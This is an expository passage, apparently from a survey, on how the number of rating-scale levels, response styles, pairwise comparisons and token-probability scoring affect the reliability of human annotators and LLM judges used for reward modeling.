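Preston and Colman had each person rate the same business on eleven scales in one questionnaire. Scales with two, three or four points did worst, and reliability improved little beyond seven. But the differences were small. Even the two-point scale had a reliability of 0.88, and none of the differences in validity was statistically significant. The 101-point scale was significantly less reliable than the eight- and nine-point scales, and people found it the slowest and hardest to use, although they liked its expressiveness most. Preston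 and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points. Because people used all the scales in one sitting, they may have remembered their earlier ratings, which would make the scales look more alike than they would in separate use.

Twenty years earlier, Cox (1980) reviewed 80 years of research in *The Optimal Number of Response Alternatives for a Scale* and gave similar advice. More options let raters report finer differences, but they add noise if raters can't use them properly. *Searching for the optimal number of response alternatives for the distress scale* summarizes his recommendations: two or three options transmit too little information, more than nine are not worthwhile, and an odd number is better where a neutral middle makes sense. Cox also warned that no single number suits every purpose.

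Later findings are mostly consistent for short scales but conflict for long ones. *Does the Number of Response Options Matter?* (2019) randomly assigned 1,358 students to answer a personality questionnaire with 2 to 11 options or on a continuous line. Precision was lower with two to five options, and nothing improved beyond six. The answers' correlations with outside criteria did not follow the same pattern as precision, so the more precise scales were not clearly more valid. *Literature review to assemble the evidence for response scales* describes an analysis of health questionnaires that favored four to six options. With more than six, the analysts typically had to merge some options to make their model fit.

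*How continuous is continuous enough?* (Yang, Sung and Chou, 2026) found benefits from much finer scales. In the study, 3,434 Taiwanese students rated their career interests in formats ranging from five points to a continuous slider. Averaged over six kinds of interest, reliability was 0.72 with five points, 0.80 with seven and 0.83 with nine. It then stayed between 0.81 and 0.83 up to 20 points, but reached 0.87 with 101 points and 0.88 with the slider. The clearest slowdown in gains came at seven to eight points. Each school class used only neighboring formats, so differences between the students could explain some of the rise beyond 20 points.

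In a simulation by Yang and colleagues, adding questions improved reliability more than using a finer scale. With 11 questions and 200 people, reliability was 0.81 with three response options and 0.86 with a continuous scale. With 21 questions, three options were enough to reach 0.90. Most annotators of AI answers give one overall rating per answer, so their ratings don't gain reliability from combining many questions.

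### What rounding costs

Even a perfectly consistent rater loses information by rounding. In *Scale Coarseness as a Methodological Artifact*, Aguinis, Pierce and Culpepper (2009) describe two people whose true opinions are 4.4 and 3.7. On a five-point scale, both have to answer 4. Rounding of this kind weakens correlations:

$$r_{\text{observed}} = a_X\, a_Y\, r_{\text{true}}$$

Here $a_X$ is the correlation between the continuous quantity $X$ and its rounded version, and $a_Y$ is the same for $Y$. If two quantities have a true correlation of 0.50, rounding both to a five-point scale reduces it to 0.44. Aguinis and colleagues found an average loss of 13% in a selection of published studies in management and applied psychology.

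The factor is easy to derive for a pass-or-fail mark. Let true quality $Q$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the mark $M$ be +1 above the mean and −1 below it. Then $M$ also has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so the correlation is just the average of $QM$. Since $M$ always has the same sign as $Q$, this product is the absolute value of $Q$:

$$\text{corr}(Q,M) = \mathbb{E}\,|Q| = 2\int_0^\infty q\,\frac{e^{-q^2/2}}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,dq = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.80$$

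A one-bit (pass/fail) rating correlates at 0.80 with true quality if the pass mark is at the mean. The correlation drops to 0.58 if 90% of answers pass and to 0.27 if 99% pass.

If a longer scale has levels of equal width that together span three standard deviations on either side of the mean, the correlation is the sum of the normal curve's heights at the boundaries between levels, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. With three levels, the boundaries are at −1 and 1, the heights sum to 0.484 and the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.563, so the correlation is 0.86. It is 0.94 for five levels, 0.97 for seven and 0.98 for ten. These values match the correction factors in Aguinis and colleagues' table, but for two levels the table gives 0.816 instead of the exact 0.798.

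The position of the boundaries can matter as much as the number of levels. Moving the two boundaries of the three-level scale to −0.61 and 0.61 raises the correlation from 0.86 to 0.90, because fewer answers fall into the middle level.

### Why extra levels stop helping

Real raters also make errors before they round. Suppose a rater perceives the true quality plus some random noise, and let $\rho$ be the share of the variation in these perceptions that comes from true quality. If the noise is also normal, the correlation between true quality and the rating is

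$$\text{corr}(Q, \text{rating}) = \sqrt{\rho}\; a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the factor for a scale with $k$ levels. No scale can push the correlation above $\sqrt{\rho}$.

We can roughly estimate $\rho$ from how often raters agree. Under this model, two raters who compare the same random pair choose the same answer with probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + \arcsin(\rho)/\pi$. The InstructGPT labelers agreed 72.6% of the time, which implies a $\rho$ of about 0.65 and a ceiling of 0.81. The table gives the correlation with true quality for a rater without noise and for one as noisy as the InstructGPT labelers.

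| Levels | No noise | Noise as estimated for InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.94 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited | 1.00 | 0.81 |

Replacing a five-point scale with an unlimited one raises the noisy rater's correlation by 0.05. Adding a second rater and averaging the two five-point ratings raises the correlation by 0.10, to 0.86. Two pass-or-fail marks from different raters do about as well as one five-point rating.

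Going from seven levels to an unlimited number helps only if raters stay almost as consistent as before. If the harder task lowers $\rho$ from 0.65 to 0.61, the gain disappears. This would explain why reliability can fall on very long scales, as it did in Preston and Colman's experiment.

A rater's perception with a reliability $\rho$ of 0.65 contains at most $-\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho)$, or 0.76 bits, of information about true quality. That is less than the 1 bit an error-free pass/fail judgment provides when half the items pass. Even a $\rho$ of 0.94, the highest reliability that Preston and Colman measured, gives only about 2 bits, equivalent to four perfectly distinguishable levels. Scales with more than four levels still help slightly because neighboring levels can overlap and still be informative on average.

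Noise can also help recover some of the detail lost to rounding if there are many raters. Aguinis and colleagues argue that adding more questions does not cancel the error from coarseness, because a person whose perception is 4.4 rounds down to 4 every time. But their simulation left out random noise. If perceptions instead scatter around 4.4 with a standard deviation of 0.5, about 42% of ratings will be 5 and 4% will be 3, and the average will be about 4.4, though a single rating per answer cannot recover this detail.

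### Differences between raters and between batches

Two people can agree about quality and still give different ratings because they have different response styles, which are habits of using a scale regardless of what is being rated. Some people favor extreme scores, while others avoid them or rarely give low ones. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) collected aesthetic judgments on a five-point scale. The share of extreme scores (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81% across annotators, and their average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65.

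Suppose one rater gives the four answers about the sky 1, 2, 4 and 5, and a more cautious rater gives them 2, 3, 3 and 4. If the first rater scores C and the second scores D, both answers get a 4 even though D is better. Developers can adjust for this by subtracting each rater's average score and dividing by that rater's standard deviation, but this assumes that all raters saw equally good answers. The adjustment also cannot separate B from C for the cautious rater, who gave both a 3.

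Response styles may also explain some of the reliability that psychologists gained from longer scales. A person who prefers extreme answers this week will probably prefer them next week, which raises test-retest reliability without making the ratings more accurate. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites estimates that such habits cause up to 25% of the variation in scores, with a larger share on a six-point scale than on a four-point one.

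People also use fewer levels of a long scale than it offers, because they favor round numbers. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) notes this habit in people and finds the same pattern in an LLM judge, whose scores cluster at 60, 70, 80 and 90.

A rating also depends on what else the rater has seen. The psychologist Allen Parducci described this in the 1960s with his range-frequency theory. According to the theory, a judgment combines an item's position between the worst and best items in the batch with its rank among them:

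$$J = w\,\frac{q - q_{\min}}{q_{\max} - q_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N-1}$$

Here $q$ is the item's quality, $N$ is the number of items, the worst item has rank 1 and $w$ is the weight of the range. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and answer C has a quality of 2. In a batch with qualities of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, its judgment is 0.73, or 3.9 on a five-point scale. In a stronger batch with qualities of 0, 2, 2.4, 2.6, 2.8 and 3, its position between worst and best is the same, but its rank falls from 5 to 2. Its judgment drops to 0.43, or 2.7 on the same scale. After rounding, the same answer gets a 4 in the first batch and a 3 in the second.

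The policy's answers should improve during training. If raters judge each answer partly by how it ranks against others in its batch, the average rating can stay flat even as quality rises. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, reports significant differences between older annotations and new human judgments of better models. Raters' standards may have changed, though better models also make different mistakes.

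### Ratings as numbers

People who average ratings assume that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 4 to 5, but raters may not treat the steps as equal. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) reports that organizers of early text generation competitions chose continuous scales for this reason, but that five-point ratings became the norm.

Liddell and Kruschke (2018) showed that treating ordinal ratings as exact numbers can produce false differences between groups, hide real ones and even reverse which group has the higher average. The rounded ratings of the sky answers can cause such a reversal. One model always gives C, which has a quality of 2 and a rating of 4. A second model gives D 60% of the time and B otherwise, so its average quality is 2.2. The five-point scale overstates the step from B to C, so the second model's average rating is only 3.8, and a developer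 who compared average ratings would pick the worse model.

Liddell and Kruschke recommend an ordered-probit model, which assumes a continuous quality behind the ratings. The model estimates the average and spread of that quality in each group, and one set of boundaries between levels for all groups. Still, averaging often works well in practice. *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales* (Kiritchenko and Mohammad, 2017) found that the mean of word ratings worked better than the median or the most common rating.

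### Comparing instead of rating

Comparisons avoid many of these problems because the rater needs no fixed idea of what a 4 means. Louis Thurstone gave them a mathematical basis in 1927 with his law of comparative judgment. Each time a person looks at an item, they perceive a value that varies around the item's true position, and they choose the item that seems higher at that moment. If the perceived values are normally distributed, then

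$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,c\,s_A s_B}}\right)$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the true positions, $s_A$ and $s_B$ are the standard deviations of the perceptions, $c$ is the correlation between them and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the simplest case, the two perceptions vary equally and independently. A gap of one standard deviation then leads people to choose the better item 76% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model replaces the normal curve with a logistic one of almost the same shape. Neither formula has room for ties, which later models add.

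A strict rater who sees every item as one point worse will still choose the same item from a pair, because the difference between the two doesn't change. But comparing every pair quickly becomes a lot of work as the number of items grows, since 100 items make 4,950 pairs.

Best-worst scaling is a compromise in which the rater sees several items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst instead of ranking them all. If a rater picks D as the best of four answers and A as the worst, this settles five of the six pairs and leaves only the order of B and C unknown. There are 12 possible responses, so one judgment carries up to 3.6 bits, compared with 4.6 for a full ranking.

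Kiritchenko and Mohammad tested best-worst scaling against a nine-point rating scale. Crowdworkers judged how positive or negative 3,207 English words and short phrases were, giving about 64,000 judgments for each method. A term's best-worst score was the share of times workers chose it as most positive minus the share of times they chose it as most negative. Kiritchenko and Mohammad then split each method's judgments into random halves and checked how well the two halves agreed on the ranking of the terms.

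The correlation between halves was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. Best-worst scaling reached 0.95 with 30% as many judgments. The gap was much larger for difficult phrases. For positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings. When the same workers rated the same term again after minutes or days, they changed their rating 37% of the time, by an average of 1.27 points.

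In their comparison, Kiritchenko and Mohammad count one best-worst judgment as equal to one rating, although the rater has to consider four items and make two choices. They did not measure time or effort. Counting this way may be fair for single words, which take a second to read, but four long answers with code or citations take far longer to check than one.

Comparisons have also done better than ratings on longer texts. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) describes an experiment by Belz and Kow in which preference judgments of computer-written weather reports and other descriptions were more sensitive to differences between systems than ratings, and depended less on the individual rater. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, annotators who compared pairs agreed more with the group's ranking than annotators who gave scores. Response styles still affected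 the comparisons in that study, as some annotators never declared a tie and others did so in up to 26% of pairs.

### Annotators of AI answers

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, collected ratings from 1 to 7 for answers from Alpaca-7B, an early open model, and separately asked people to compare pairs of the same answers, with ties allowed. The ratings gave the same result as the comparison in only 40.6% of 500 pairs.

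| Outcome | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Same winner | 27.3% |
| Tie in both | 13.3% |
| Tie in the ratings only | 27.5% |
| Tie in the comparison only | 17.5% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% |

About three quarters of the mismatches involve a tie in one format. Even when both formats produced a winner, agreement was weak, at 66% compared with about 50% by chance. Two unrelated sets of labels with the same shares of ties and wins would match in 33% of all pairs, not far below the observed 40.6%.

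The seven-point scale produced ties in 41% of pairs. If ratings had followed a normal distribution over seven equal-width levels, only about 23% of random pairs would have tied. Ties were more common partly because annotators gave mostly high scores, with about 80% of answers above 4 and many at 7. The pairs also contained answers from the same model to the same instruction, which tend to be similar in quality.

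People also seem to notice different things when they compare answers than when they rate them separately. In one case, people comparing two answers preferred a dense one to a dull one, while people rating them separately marked the dense answer down for not following the instructions. Adding levels would not resolve this kind of disagreement. Noise probably explains much of the remaining disagreement, since the pairs on which ratings and comparisons disagreed were also closer in quality.

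Later work with newer models has found similar inconsistency within a single format. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people judge pairs of AI answers twice, three days apart, on a scale from "A much better" to "B much better". They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, with 73.9% consistency when they had first called one answer much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be chance, but it fits Thurstone's law, under which smaller gaps produce less consistent choices. The researchers used only the stronger preferences to test their models.

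Annotators can be fairly consistent when they rate the same item twice. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) had annotators rate how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale, then showed them some pairs again in reverse order. Their ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points, depending on the question. No rating changed by more than one point, so between a fifth and a third of the repeated ratings changed. Similarity may be easier to judge than quality, and the annotators were more consistent about form than about meaning.

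The evidence is good that annotators of AI answers are noisy, leave parts of the scale almost unused and give different verdicts when the format changes. The best number of levels is much less certain, because none of these studies had annotators rate the same AI answers on scales of different lengths. Preston and Colman made that comparison with shops and restaurants, but their respondents knew what they were rating from experience, whereas an annotator may have to check an unfamiliar proof. For such a proof, a pass/fail judgment could be more reliable than a seven-point rating, or the extra levels could let the annotator give credit for the parts that are right.

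Best-worst scaling and Parducci's theory also need tests on long AI answers, where reading takes most of the time and an annotator may forget earlier items in the batch. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides data for comparing formats. For each of 50 open-ended prompts, 25 people rated each of 15 answers, and 25 people compared each of ten pairs of answers. With that many judgments per item, researchers can separate random errors from lasting differences in taste, which a single rating per answer mixes together.

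## How do language models use a rating scale when they judge?

Few developers can pay 25 people to rate every answer, and reinforcement learning needs new scores throughout training because the policy keeps writing new answers. Many developers therefore use an LLM judge, a language model that reads a prompt and an answer and writes a score. Researchers can afford to have a judge score the same answer many times, so they can measure how it uses the scale more precisely than they could for a person. Most of the judges they have tested leave much of the scale unused, and many give the same answer different scores on different attempts.

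### Ties and unstable scores

*Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (Girrbach, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 judges on 5,000 prompts. Each prompt had two answers, one of which GPT-4 had preferred. The judges saw one answer at a time, with no correct answer for comparison, and scored it ten times with some randomness in their output. One version of the instructions asked for a score from 1 to 5, and another asked for 1 to 10.

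The most consistent judges, Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B, gave their most frequent score only 70% to 80% of the time. Llama 8B and Prometheus 7B did so 40% to 50% of the time, even though Prometheus was built for judging. Scores were also high on the ten-point scale, where preferred answers often averaged above 8. Qwen2.5 70B and Selene 70B gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

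When good and bad answers are scored about a point apart, a random change of one point can be as large as the real difference between them. If four equally good answers get 8, 8, 8 and 7, GRPO gives the answer scored 7 an advantage of −1.5 and each of the others 0.5, so the policy learns to favor three of the answers over one that is just as good.

The judges very often gave both answers in a pair the same score. On the five-point scale, Llama 70B tied 42.5% of pairs, scored the preferred answer higher in 50.1%, and scored it lower in 7.4%. The table gives this breakdown for five of the judges and the average of all 12.

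| Judge | 5 points: higher | 5 points: tie | 5 points: lower | 10 points: higher | 10 points: tie | 10 points: lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
| Selene 70B | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 35.7% | 51.8% | 12.5% | 38.9% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| Qwen3 32B | 37.1% | 51.4% | 11.5% | 49.8% | 27.9% | 22.3% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |
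| Average of 12 | 33.8% | 53.2% | 13.0% | 43.2% | 35.6% | 21.2% |

On a ten-point scale, Llama 70B scored the preferred answer strictly higher more often, but the share of pairs in which it scored that answer at least as high as the other fell from 92.6% to 88.3%, because it now ranked some formerly tied pairs in the wrong order. For InternLM2.5 20B, the share of ties fell by 35 percentage points, and the pairs that were no longer tied split almost evenly between the right and wrong order, as they would by chance.

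For most of the 12 judges, the longer scale added nearly as many false distinctions as true ones. Across all 12, it reduced ties by 17.6 percentage points, with 9.4 points becoming correct orderings and 8.2 becoming incorrect ones. Breaking the remaining ties at random would give an average accuracy of 60.4% on the five-point scale and 61.0% on the ten-point scale. However, GPT-4's preferences are themselves imperfect, and pairs that tie on a short scale are probably the hardest to order.

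A developer can remove the randomness by having the judge always write its most likely score, but that score still depends on how the instructions are worded. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, gave 25 judges the same items under two instructions with the same meaning, and compared how often the two scores agreed with how often each judge agreed with itself on an identical prompt. Rewording lowered agreement by 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5, by 5.7 points when they judged whether a statement was true, and by 3.4 to 4.5 points when they chose between two texts. Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time it saw the same prompt, but only 66.8% of the time after rewording. Five options allow more disagreement than two, but coherence was still the least stable task when Bellibatlu and colleagues collapsed its scale to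 two levels.

### The numbers at the ends of the scale

Developers often treat a 4 out of 5 and an 80 out of 100 as the same judgment. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Same Judgment, Different Scores* by having GPT-5-mini score the same 2,284 answers on thirteen scales. They kept everything else fixed and converted the scores to a 0–100 range.

Switching from a scale of 0 to 5 to one of twelve others moved 14.2% of scores by more than 10 points and 5.7% by more than 20. A shifted range from 0.74 to 1.48 had the largest effect, moving 24.0% of scores by more than 10 points. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, this range lowered the average score from 97.4 to 89.9, and a narrow range from 0.3 to 0.7 lowered it to 88.3. Rounding may explain part of the drop on the narrow range, because a judge that keeps to one decimal place can give only five different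 scores there. Scores moved more on tasks that call for judgment, such as rating writing, than on mathematics, science and code with checkable answers.

Kim and colleagues then varied the width of the range and the position of its ends separately, this time using a 0-to-100 scale as the reference.

| Range | Width | Scores that moved by more than 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 0.74 | 16.0% |
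| 0.74 to 15.74 | 15 | 9.6% |
| 1.0 to 2.0 | 1 | 14.2% |
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 1 | 16.0% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 1 | 59.2% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 1 | 81.5% |

Making the range twenty times as wide reduced the share of moved scores by 6.4 percentage points. Shifting the range from 6.0–7.0 to 6.2–7.2, without changing its width, raised the share by 65.5 percentage points, because the judge gives certain numbers more often than others. On the 6.2–7.2 range, it gave 7.0, which converts to 80 out of 100, in 58.5% of cases, whereas on the 0–5 scale it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. An unusual maximum does no harm if a number the judge gives often is close to it. On a range from 1.3 to 2.04, for example, the judge often gave 2.0, which converts to 95, and only 12.1% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

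Telling the judge to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent answer helped greatly on mathematics. For the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores more than 10 points away from those on the 0-to-5 scale fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, perhaps because it is hard to say exactly when an open-ended answer is excellent.

Lowering a judge's scores by the same amount for every answer to a prompt, such as 0.2 points, changes neither the optimal policy nor the GRPO advantages. A shift causes problems when it affects some answers more than others, or when a developer compares the scores with a fixed pass mark. A judge can separate good answers from bad ones well even when its scores are very sensitive to the range. Llama-3.1-70B separated correct from incorrect answers to science and mathematics questions better than Qwen3-8B did (0.888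 against 0.841, where 0.5 is chance). Yet moving from the 0-to-5 scale to the shifted range changed 94.0% of Llama-3.1-70B's scores by more than 10 points, compared with 15.7% of Qwen3-8B's.

GPT-5-mini gave a 5 in 78.9% of cases on a scale from 0 to 5. If it used only whole numbers, each score carried at most 1.2 bits of information on average, out of a possible 2.6. Many of the answers were correct and deserved full marks, but an average of 97.4 on Arena-Hard leaves almost no room to reward a better answer.

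### Ceilings and unused levels

Judges can give most answers a score near the top of the scale even when the instructions define every level. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked four judges to score solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10, reserving 10 for solutions that were completely correct and rigorous. Each problem had one solution by an expert and nine by language models, of which five were wrong. The two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions a score close to 10, while the two GPT-OSS judges spread their scores over the whole scale.

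Son and colleagues had each judge score every solution 64 times and averaged the results. Counting a tie as half, the GPT-OSS judges ranked a correct solution above a wrong one 71.4% and 69.0% of the time, and the Qwen3 judges did so 69.5% and 65.8% of the time. The difference is small given how differently the judges use the scale, and the averaging may explain why. If a judge gives one solution a 10 nine times out of ten and another a 10 half the time, it still separates them on average, even if both usually get high marks. With a single score per solution, the crowding of scores at the top of the scale would probably reduce accuracy more.

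Judges can score more harshly than human raters. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared the two on essays by English learners, scored on five levels. Of the human labels, 36.3% were level 4 or 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev each gave those levels at most 4.2% of the time. Jev is a decision model, which returns probabilities for the permitted answers and writes no text. In the paper's main tests, these four judges exactly matched the human label 13% to 30% of the time, while a human rater matched the rounded average of the other raters 51.4% of the time.

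Perplexity's Decider, a second decision model, came much closer to the raters' scores. It put 10.7% of scores at the top two levels when it chose the most likely level, and it matched 51.0% of labels when it rounded its average level. Rao and Callison-Burch suspect that the raters followed conventions missing from the judges' instructions, though that would not explain why the Decider did so well. Rounding the labels also exaggerates the gap between judges and raters, because nearly half the labels lay halfway between two levels and were rounded up. Even so, a developer who assumed that all judges are too generous and lowered their scores would make these essay ratings worse.

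### Finer scores from token probabilities

Before a language model writes each token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. If the instructions tell a judge to write only a score, these probabilities show how strongly it favors each number. Let $q(s)$ be the probability of writing the score $s$. Dividing by the total for all permitted scores removes the probability of writing anything else, and the expected score on a ten-point scale is then

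$$\bar{s} = \sum_{s=1}^{10} s\,p(s), \qquad p(s) = \frac{q(s)}{\sum_{k=1}^{10} q(k)}$$

Suppose a judge scores the two correct answers about the sky, C and the fuller D, with these probabilities.

| Score | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Most likely | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 10% | 30% | 50% | 10% | 0% | 8 | 7.6 |
| D | 0% | 10% | 55% | 30% | 5% | 8 | 8.3 |

C's expected score is 0.1 × 6 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.5 × 8 + 0.1 × 9 = 7.6. A judge that always writes its most likely score gives both answers an 8. If it draws one score at random for each answer, D scores higher 55% of the time, the two tie 33.5% of the time and C scores higher 11.5% of the time. D's expected score is always 0.7 higher than C's.

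That gap is large enough to change which response the policy gives most often. In the earlier example, the reference policy gave C twice as often as D, and with $\beta = 1$, D needed a reward more than 0.69 higher to overtake C. C keeps its two-to-one lead if the reward is the most likely score, but D moves just ahead if the reward is the expected score.

Averaging repeated scores gives nearly the same result but takes more computation. With ten random scores per answer, D's average would be higher about 98% of the time. Averaging noisy scores can therefore recover detail that a coarse scale rounds away, just as averaging across many human raters can. Son and colleagues had the GPT-OSS judges score the mathematics solutions from 1 to 10, from 0 to 7, and as right or wrong. When they averaged 64 scores per solution, all three scales gave nearly the same ranking, with correlations between 0.91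 and 0.96.

### Gains and failures

Girrbach and colleagues compared expected scores with the whole numbers that judges wrote on a ten-point scale. They measured how often each judge scored the preferred answer higher, breaking ties at random and averaging over ten sets of pairs. They also had each judge score answers from 22 models to 1,000 prompts and correlated the resulting rankings with GPT-5-mini's.

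| Judge | Accuracy on pairs, written score | Accuracy on pairs, expected score | Rank correlation, written score | Rank correlation, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 74% | 80% | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76% | 80% | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Selene 70B | 78% | 82% | 0.40 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3 14B | 74% | 64% | 0.40 | −0.15 |

The method helped three of these judges but failed for the fourth, whose expected scores tended slightly to rank better answers lower. Girrbach and colleagues attribute this to poorly calibrated probabilities. The way the model writes numbers may also contribute. Qwen models write one digit at a time, so a method that reads only the first token could read a 10, the best score, as a 1, the worst. Prometheus failed completely because it did not follow the instruction to write only a score.

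Two other methods worked better for Qwen3 14B. Asking the model whether the answer is good and using the probability of "yes" as the score gave a rank correlation of 0.41, although most of these probabilities were close to 0 or 1. A probe, a small classifier that predicts quality from the judge's internal activations, reached 0.46. The probe is trained on preference data, so part of its advantage comes from learning which answers GPT-4 preferred.

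*TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) is designed to make a judge's scores agree with its own choices between two answers. The judge scores each answer out of 100, and the method computes the expected score and converts it back to a five-point scale. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, the share of pairs on which scores and choices conflicted fell from 23.3% to 14.9%. Using the expected score alone reduced it to 17.1%, and using the 100-point scale alone reduced it to 17.9%. With GPT-4o as the judge, the share fell from 28.0% to 22.6%.

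Wang and colleagues count tied scores as a conflict when the judge prefers one answer, so even breaking the ties at random would remove about half of these conflicts. TrustJudge improved accuracy much less than consistency. On the five-point scale, its score for Llama 70B was closer to the human-checked reference than the ordinary score was in 51.8% of cases.

*JudgeMoE* (Liu, James and colleagues, 2026) compared five rating ranges, from 1–3 to 1–100, against human labels, which are a stricter test. In most of the usable runs, expected scores correlated better with the labels than most likely scores did. No range was best overall, and each of the five was best for at least one combination of judge and data set.

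JudgeMoE combines the probabilities from six small judges before turning them into a single score. A network trained on human labels sets each judge's weight for each answer, and the method multiplies the weighted distributions together. Over ten combinations of data set and scale, the learned weights gave an average correlation with human scores of 0.383, compared with 0.304 for equal weights. The best single judge in each combination averaged 0.341, and JudgeMoE's advantage over it could be chance. When Liu and colleagues added six more combinations, the advantage was clearer, at 0.039.

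The method did worse than the best single judge on conversations from TopicalChat. On translations scored from 1 to 5, its correlation was close to zero, at 0.038, compared with 0.141 for the best single judge. Because the method multiplies probabilities, one weak judge can nearly rule out the right score by giving it a probability close to zero. Keeping only the best two judges and retraining raised the correlation to 0.165. On a scale from 1 to 10, the full method did better than the best single judge even on translations, with a correlation of 0.229 compared with 0.180.

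### Do the decimals track quality?

An expected score of 8.3 looks precise, but the judge's probabilities may reflect its taste for long answers or certain numbers as well as quality. Liu and colleagues state the condition under which the expected score is the best possible summary. Let $P$ be the judge's probabilities for an answer, $Y$ the score a person would give and $a$ any number used to summarise $P$. The average squared error is

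$$\mathbb{E}\big[(Y-a)^2 \mid P\big] = \text{Var}(Y \mid P) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid P] - a\big)^2$$

The error is smallest when $a$ equals the average human score for answers that receive the same token probabilities from the judge. The judge's expected score equals that average only if its probabilities are calibrated to human scores. Liu and colleagues checked the calibration of JudgeMoE's final scores but not of its token probabilities. Probabilities that rank answers correctly can still distort the policy if they make some of the gaps between scores too large.

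For training, the decimals matter most when two answers have the same written score. Llama 70B tied 27% of the pairs that Girrbach and colleagues drew from Tülu, a large preference data set, on the ten-point scale, and the expected score raised its accuracy from 73% to 75%. If only the tied pairs changed, the decimals put roughly 57% of them in the order GPT-4 preferred, compared with 50% by chance, though rounding alone could shift this estimate by a few points. The gain was much larger on some other data sets, such as from 72% to 85% on RewardBench-2, so the decimals carry some information. But on MT-Bench, where people supplied the preferences, the three judges that benefited gained only 2 or 3 points, and across the data sets with human ratings their correlations did not improve consistently.

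A judge's agreement with another language model is weak evidence that its ratings are good, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. On all seven sets of graded ratings that Rao and Callison-Burch studied, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. On the essays, the average agreement was 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels, where 1 is perfect. When Jev, one of the judges, was most confident in a wrong rating, the other judges gave the same wrong rating 96% of the time, about twice as often as would be expected if their errors were independent. Jev's confidence was somewhat higher for correct ratings on six of the seven sets, but on the essays it distinguished right ratings from wrong ones no better than chance.

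Wang and colleagues used DPO to train policies on preferences from either five-point scores or expected scores from a 100-point scale. Llama-3.1-8B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark scored by GPT-4o, was 20.9% with the five-point scores and 24.2% with the expected scores. After correcting for the judge's preference for long answers, the rates were 19.1% and 20.5%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the same correction reduced the gain from 3.7 points to 1.7. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from longer answers, and with 805 questions the remaining differences could be due to chance.

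A better test would use pairs of answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, with the same written score and about the same length. People would choose the better answer in each pair, or a program would check which one is correct. If the answer with the higher expected score won clearly more than half the time, the decimals in the expected score would add information to the reward. If it won about half the time, using the decimals would replace a harmless tie with a random preference, which GRPO would then amplify.

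## What does a comparison of two answers leave out?

Raters who compare two answers don't have to score them on a scale, but the comparison records only which answer won, not how much better it was. Correcting dangerous medical advice therefore counts as one win, the same as correcting a spelling mistake.

In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) compare two models on three prompts. On one prompt, model A avoids a critical medical error that model B makes, an advantage worth 100. On the other two, model B has slightly better spelling and style, worth 0.2 on each. Model B wins two of the three comparisons, although model A is better by 99.6 in total.

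### The impossibility theorem

Whitfill and Slocum start from a developer's preferences over whole models. If these satisfy four standard axioms of decision theory (completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence), the developer ranks models by a sum over prompts:

$$U(\pi) = \sum_x \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Adding a constant to every reward on one prompt does not change how policies rank by average reward, and neither does multiplying all rewards on all prompts by the same positive number. Multiplying the rewards on only one prompt by a positive number can change the ranking, because that prompt then counts for more or less. But it leaves every comparison between two answers to the same prompt unchanged, so we cannot tell from these comparisons how much each prompt counts.

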